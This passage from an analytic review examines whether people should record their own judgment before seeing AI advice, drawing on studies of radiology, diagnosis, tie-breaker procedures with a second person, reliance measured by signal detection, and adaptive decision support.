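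Vicente and Matute expected people to resist the AI more when following it meant missing a disease than when it meant a false alarm. Neither of the two experiments designed to test this found a reliable difference, possibly because the participants were laypeople and the patients weren't real. The researchers invented the disease partly for ethical reasons, which also make it hard to test deliberately wrong advice when the stakes are real.

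Higher stakes could make people more careful. In the experiments on saying "I don't know", participants were more likely to override the AI, and were more accurate, when money was at stake. But Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for good work had no consistent effect, and a small payment doesn't reproduce the stakes of treating a patient. Higher stakes can also make people more likely to follow the AI. Vicente and Matute point out that someone who expects blame for contradicting it may follow its advice against their own judgment.

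### Later learning and the present case

Education researchers test what students can do later, while most studies of AI advice score the decision a person makes with the advice. An intervention can have a large effect on one and no effect on the other. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues. The AI that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by about 36 points out of 100, but made practically no difference to scores on an exam taken without AI a few minutes later.

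The harm from unrestricted access is less certain than it first appeared. The students came from only 44 classrooms, and when the analysis accounts for this, the loss of about 5 points on the exam is not statistically significant (*p* = .11).

The better test scores in Singapore reflect later learning, so they are not evidence that judging first will improve today's diagnoses. The experiments in which judging first made little difference to accuracy also don't show that it is useless for training, because most of them never tested people later.

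### Chosen problems and routine cases

Kapur and Bielaczyc arranged the goals in the footballer problem so that the obvious methods would visibly fail. Nobody arranges X-rays this way, so a radiologist who overlooks a faint fracture sees what looks like a normal wrist, with no sign that the method was wrong. Many other cases are so clear that an experienced radiologist would learn little from attempting them.

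Experts are also right much more often than the students, who fail by design. Suppose a specialist and an AI are each right in 95% of cases and make independent errors. In a hundred cases, the specialist would be wrong and the AI right about five times, and the reverse would also happen about five times. The specialist therefore has far fewer failures to learn from than the students do, and the AI's advice could lead the specialist to unlearn something true as often as it could correct a mistake.

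Expertise may reduce that risk. In the research that Columbia DBMI describes, physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis, and people with more clinical experience were better at resisting the argument. But in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Cognitive load theory gives some reason to think experts can cope with trying first, but not that they will recognize bad advice.

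### Putting the lesson back

A defender of the comparison could accept all this about a single piece of advice but argue that a long series of cases can work like a lesson. Suppose the radiologist records a judgment, sees the AI's answer, and later receives a reliable result with an explanation of what the X-ray showed. After fifty similar wrists, the radiologist has had much of what students get. The radiologist can then learn even from wrong advice, by seeing which kinds of fracture the AI tends to miss. The recorded first judgments let the radiologist tell their own mistakes from the AI's.

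Berger and colleagues' analysis gives this argument some support. They compared people using AI with either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. In studies where the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback on the correct ones, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. This fits the idea that people need to know the outcome before they can judge an explanation. However, only 24 of the 370 results came from studies with both, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same.

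A direct comparison of feedback with advice turned out to be hard to interpret. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed data from Cabitza and Vicente (2026), in which 221 people practised diagnosis with an AI and then worked alone. One group had received feedback after each case, while two others had received only the AI's advice, with or without its confidence. Some of the later cases depended on a diagnostic sign that nobody had told participants about:

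| Type of case | Feedback | Advice | Advice with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed sign | 56% | 48% | 46% |
| Known signs | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| All cases | 66% | 65% | 66% |

People who had received feedback did better on the cases with the undisclosed sign. They may have discovered the sign, or they may just have become more inclined to answer "positive", which was the right answer in all of those cases. Their lower score on the other cases is consistent with the second explanation. Overall, the three groups scored about the same.

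Two studies come closer to the workplace or to a lasting result. Sketchy, a medical education company, describes research by Korom and colleagues (2025) in Nairobi clinics, where an AI checked clinicians' notes as they wrote them and flagged possible problems. Clinicians with the AI did better than those without it, and the flags became rarer over time. Sketchy takes the drop in flags as a sign of learning, though the clinicians may also have learned how to write notes that the AI wouldn't flag.

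The other study, by Corbett and Tangen (2026), involved 375 people who strongly believed something false about psychology. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that corrected it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues calculate that these people's belief was then 37 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than among people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. Two months later it was still 21 points lower than in that group, and 8 points lower than among people who had read a textbook correction. The conversations had the main parts of productive failure, since the AI started from the person's own wrong answer and explained what was wrong with it. This was possible because the researchers already knew which beliefs were false.

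A supervisor can provide some of what a lesson would when nobody knows the answer in advance. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on Teng and colleagues' trial, contrasts that trial with a study in which working with AI helped students learn to appraise its output, and suggests that supervision may explain the difference.

These conditions are hard to meet. In Trattner's theory, even a correct explanation from an independent source is not enough, because people must also recognize unprompted when the same rule applies to a new case. A radiology department that follows up on its fracture cases could meet some of these conditions, but a bank could not meet them for the loans it refuses.

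A hospital could restore nearly all the features of a lesson by having its radiologists practise on old X-rays with known outcomes. Their mistakes would harm no one, and the hospital could choose cases that expose common errors. But this practice would itself be a lesson, so the hospital still wouldn't know whether radiologists should judge before seeing the AI's advice when a patient is waiting for a diagnosis.

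## When and how should a first judgment be required?

A first judgment is most useful when the person has real evidence to base it on, the AI is not much more accurate than they are, and there is a plan for what happens when the two disagree. Judge-first procedures usually leave the same person to resolve the disagreement, and people tend to do this badly. Having a second person judge the case independently works better, but it takes extra work in about a third of cases and on average only matches the AI alone.

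### Asking a second person

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case separately, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie. Neither person sees the AI's answer, so nobody has to decide whether to trust it.

The researchers simulated the procedure with ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and predicting re-arrest. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people and used the answers those people had given without AI to work out what each pair and the AI would have decided. They then compared the results with the answers people gave with AI advice.

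The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although in four the difference could be due to chance. The overall advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The re-arrest task strongly affects that figure because it supplied 1,983 of the 3,220 cases. If each dataset counts equally, the average is about 3.4 points.

The procedure needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset (one passage of the paper gives the lower figure as 22%). At the average rate of 34%, a hospital with similar results would need about ten second opinions for each extra correct decision.

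### Who should settle a disagreement?

Berger and colleagues' pooled estimates show where the advantage comes from. The AI disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People with AI advice adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They therefore reached the right answer in about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements (21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.80).

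A second person chose the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. The second person therefore settles about 21 of the disagreements correctly (21 × 0.71 + 13 × 0.47). The table compares this with two simpler rules. Its last column adds the 56 cases in which the first person and the AI agreed on the right answer, which we get by subtracting the 21 disagreements where the AI was right from the 77 cases it gets right on average.

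| How disagreements end | Settled correctly when the AI was right (21 cases) | Settled correctly when the AI was wrong (13 cases) | Correct disagreements out of 34 | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person always keeps their answer | 0 | 13 | 13 | 69 |
| The person decides with the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 73.5 |
| A second person decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 | 77 |
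| The AI's answer always stands | 21 | 0 | 21 | 77 |

On these averages, the procedure with a second person is no more accurate than the AI alone, although in some tasks the tie-breaker procedure did beat the AI. Berger and colleagues also argue that law and ethics require a person to approve high-stakes decisions. If so, a procedure that matches the AI's accuracy and has a human approve every answer has some value, though it takes a lot of human work.

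The tie-breaker procedure is also a poor defence against the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the second person sided with it more than half the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary AI advice when the AI was wrong, but it did better overall because the AI was usually right.

The 13 disagreements also account for only part of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 23 cases out of a hundred, and in the other ten the person made the same mistake, so no second person checked the answer. Showing advice only when it contradicts the first answer would miss these shared mistakes too.

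### Were these really first judgments?

The comparison does not directly test whether another approach works better than judging first, because in most of the datasets people did not record a judgment just before seeing the advice. They did so only in the re-arrest task, the deepfake task and one of the two skin cancer tasks. In the other skin cancer study, dermatologists gave their unaided answers in an earlier phase. In the two colonoscopy datasets, doctors gave theirs at least two weeks before. In the remaining four (two sets of product reviews, hotel reviews and news headlines), one group had AI advice and another did not, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their minds.

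The 34% and 80% figures are therefore only a rough guide to how people behave when they judge first. But the central result does not depend on the indirect comparisons. In the three datasets where people actually judged first, the tie-breaker's advantage was 5.8, 4.6 and 4.7 points, slightly more than in most of the others.

A bigger uncertainty is whether a real second person would do as well as a simulated one. The tie-breakers in this analysis had answered the question on their own, without knowing there was a tie. A radiologist who is asked about a disputed X-ray knows that it is difficult and may know which colleague read it first. That might make the reading more careful or less independent.

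### Reluctance or poor judgment?

People could handle disagreements badly because they can't tell right advice from wrong, or because they are too reluctant to accept any of it. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to distinguish how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

discrimination (*d*′) = *z*(right advice accepted) − *z*(wrong advice accepted)

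bias (*c*) = −½ × [*z*(right advice accepted) + *z*(wrong advice accepted)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In the pooled estimates, when advice contradicted people's own judgment, they accepted 34% of the right advice (*z* = −0.41) and 20% of the wrong advice (*z* = −0.84). Discrimination is therefore 0.43, where 0 means that people can't tell right advice from wrong. The bias is 0.63, where a value above 0 means that they lean towards rejecting advice.

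Both weaknesses matter, but correcting the reluctance alone would improve little on always following the AI. With a discrimination of 0.43, people would do best by accepting about 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice. They would then settle about 21.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly, half a case more than if they always followed the AI. To improve further, they would have to recognize bad advice more accurately, which recording an answer first does not reliably teach them to do.

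Explanations did not solve the problem either. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 versions in which the AI explained its answer or gave other extra information. The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate than people with this kind of help in 11 comparisons and less accurate in three.

All three exceptions came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 51% of the time without help, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer along with a statement of its accuracy did 6 points better than the tie-breaker procedure. When people know very little about a task, telling them how accurate the AI is can work better than asking for an independent opinion.

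### Why a better AI makes rejection more costly

As an AI improves, there are fewer mistakes for a sceptical person to catch and more good advice for them to reject. The earlier invented example, in which a person is right 70% of the time and the AI's errors are independent of theirs, shows how quickly the balance changes:

| The AI is right | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Ratio |
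|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 21% of cases | 21% of cases | 1 to 1 |
| 85% of the time | 25.5% | 10.5% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 95% of the time | 28.5% | 3.5% | 8.1 to 1 |

Suppose that judging first makes this person 10 percentage points more likely to reject the AI's answer whenever the two disagree. With the 95% accurate AI, the change gains about 0.35 correct decisions per hundred cases and loses 2.85. This net loss disappears when the person is as accurate as the AI, so a hospital needs to know how its own staff compare with the AI on its own cases, which it can't learn from the manufacturer's accuracy figure.

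The same logic limits what a second person can add. If each person is right 70% of the time and all errors are independent, the tie-breaker procedure is more accurate than the AI alone until the AI is right about 84% of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, concludes more generally that the procedure does best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

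The companion paper also compares the procedure with a majority vote of three people. In six datasets, replacing one of the three with an AI improved accuracy by up to 10 points and required 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The tie-breaker procedure could save work for an organization that already collects several opinions on each case, but it adds work where one person now decides alone.

### What should the person record?

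A full answer is the most useful thing to record, because it shows whether the person and the AI disagree. Recording it can also add little time, as with the radiologists at Mars, who took about as long whether they judged before or after seeing the AI's answer. A system that compares the two answers should not show the AI the person's answer until the AI has finished its own.

A confidence rating is quicker, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment. A short written reason might help a colleague understand a disagreement later, but it could also make the writer more attached to the answer. There is little direct evidence on whether writing a reason does more good than harm.

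Another possibility is to have people answer only parts of a question, without seeing the AI's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared this with showing people the AI's two best answers, on 122 low-confidence questions. On the 46 questions the AI got right, people were correct 44% of the time without help, 61% with the two answers, and 36% when answering parts of the question. On the questions the AI got wrong, the two answers made no significant difference. Hiding the AI's answers may well have reduced overreliance, but people also lost the benefit of the good ones.

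Longer work, such as a report, may have no short answer to record in advance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried asking questions about the AI's plan instead. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and put a mistake in three of the plans. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

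People who looked for assumptions were the least likely to accept faulty work, and people who considered a failed step were the most likely. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. The experiment is evidence that some questions work better than others, but not that asking questions works better than asking none. The paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong.

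A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed two of the raw findings and makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, looking for assumptions made feedback less accurate than answering no questions did, and feedback was more accurate on tasks with a mistake in the plan. Both reversals would make sense if inaccurate feedback had been coded as accurate, but Ghosh and colleagues do not mention this possibility. Everyone had seen the draft before answering, so this was not a judge-first procedure.

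### Letting software choose the kind of help

If no single procedure suits every case, software could choose one for each case. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using questions about exercise. In one question, a cook wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and the participant chooses between a set of exercises that includes pilates and yoga and one that includes running and rope skipping.

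For each question, the software chose between no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and a button that revealed the recommendation. It had learned from 142 earlier participants which choice tended to lead to a right answer, given the topic, the person's record and how much they enjoy mental effort. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, this produced more correct answers than always showing a recommendation and explanation. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that some groups also did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people who enjoy mental effort got 75% right, compared with the AI's 71%.

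The researchers told the software whether the AI was right on each question, information that no real system has. Much of the improvement came from withholding help when the AI was wrong. A news article from Harvard's engineering school says that the system takes account of how confident the AI is. A working version would have to do that, but an AI can be confident and wrong. The experiments therefore show what adaptive help could achieve if software could reliably detect the AI's mistakes.

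Software aimed at learning was less successful. In the first experiment, it taught people more than the software aimed at accuracy did, but only those who enjoy mental effort less. It did not do so in the second experiment. There, the same kind of people learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often.

None of the four choices required a first judgment, but a designer could add one, for example when the AI's confidence is low or when the person has done well on similar cases. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes another system, Modiste, which starts with no information about a person and learns which kind of support suits them. This approach fits the conclusion of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

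### When is it worth requiring?

People need something to base a first judgment on. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) distinguish between looking up facts and weighing evidence. An accountant can look up the date and amount of a loan in a signed agreement, and anyone can check the result. Deciding whether a manager's email is credible evidence that a company will soon refinance its debts requires the accountant to weigh evidence. An independent opinion could add something to the second task, but guessing the loan's date would only waste time.

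Huang and colleagues propose that accountants record their own estimate, see the AI's output with links to its sources, check it, and then write a conclusion. They have not tested whether this improves accountants' judgments. They also point out that mandatory checks can take up scarce time or become a formality.

The person must also be able to catch at least some of the AI's mistakes. Before introducing a rule, an organization can check this by giving staff old cases that the AI got wrong and seeing how they do without help. In Berger and colleagues' pooled figures, people were right in about 57% of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 73% of those it got right. If staff are also wrong in nearly all the cases the AI gets wrong, their first judgments can't offer much protection.

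If judging first really adds 57 seconds per case, the difference observed in Everett and colleagues' trial, a doctor who sees 40 patients a day would need another 38 minutes. A hospital could limit the added time by requiring first judgments only for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm and there is time to think.

Whatever the task, staff should know in advance what to do when they disagree with the AI. They might order another test, look at the case again or ask a colleague. If a colleague decides, the simulations suggest choosing a good one and showing them neither answer. The least accurate third of people scored 17 points higher than with ordinary AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the tie, but 1 point lower when the tie-breaker was no better than they were. The 17-point gain is probably exaggerated, because Berger and colleagues identified the most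 accurate people from the same answers that they then used to break ties.

Cases where the doctor and the AI agree also need occasional random checks by a second person. In the pooled figures, about ten of every 66 agreed answers were wrong, or roughly one in seven. A hospital with better doctors and a better AI would find fewer mistakes, but it would have to check its own cases to know how many.

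### First judgments for training

An organization that needs its staff to keep their skills has a reason to require first judgments even if the AI is more accurate, though it wouldn't need them for every case. Cabitza and colleagues recommend regular periods of judging first. One proposal goes further and has software pick a small share of cases at random, hiding the AI's answer until the person has responded. Staff would then practise on ordinary cases and couldn't save their effort for a test they knew was coming.

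The proposal to require a first judgment on a sample of cases needs testing, and people would probably learn little from it unless they later found out the right answer. It would also measure skill only roughly. If a radiologist reads 2,000 X-rays a year and judges 5% of them before seeing the AI's advice, the hospital gets 100 unaided answers. At an accuracy of about 85%, the margin of error is plus or minus 7 percentage points, so the hospital could detect a serious decline but not a slight one.

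Random selection would also let the hospital compare the two orders on its own patients, since which cases came with advice from the start would depend only on chance. The hospital would need roughly 2,000 cases in each order, all with outcomes it could check, to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy.
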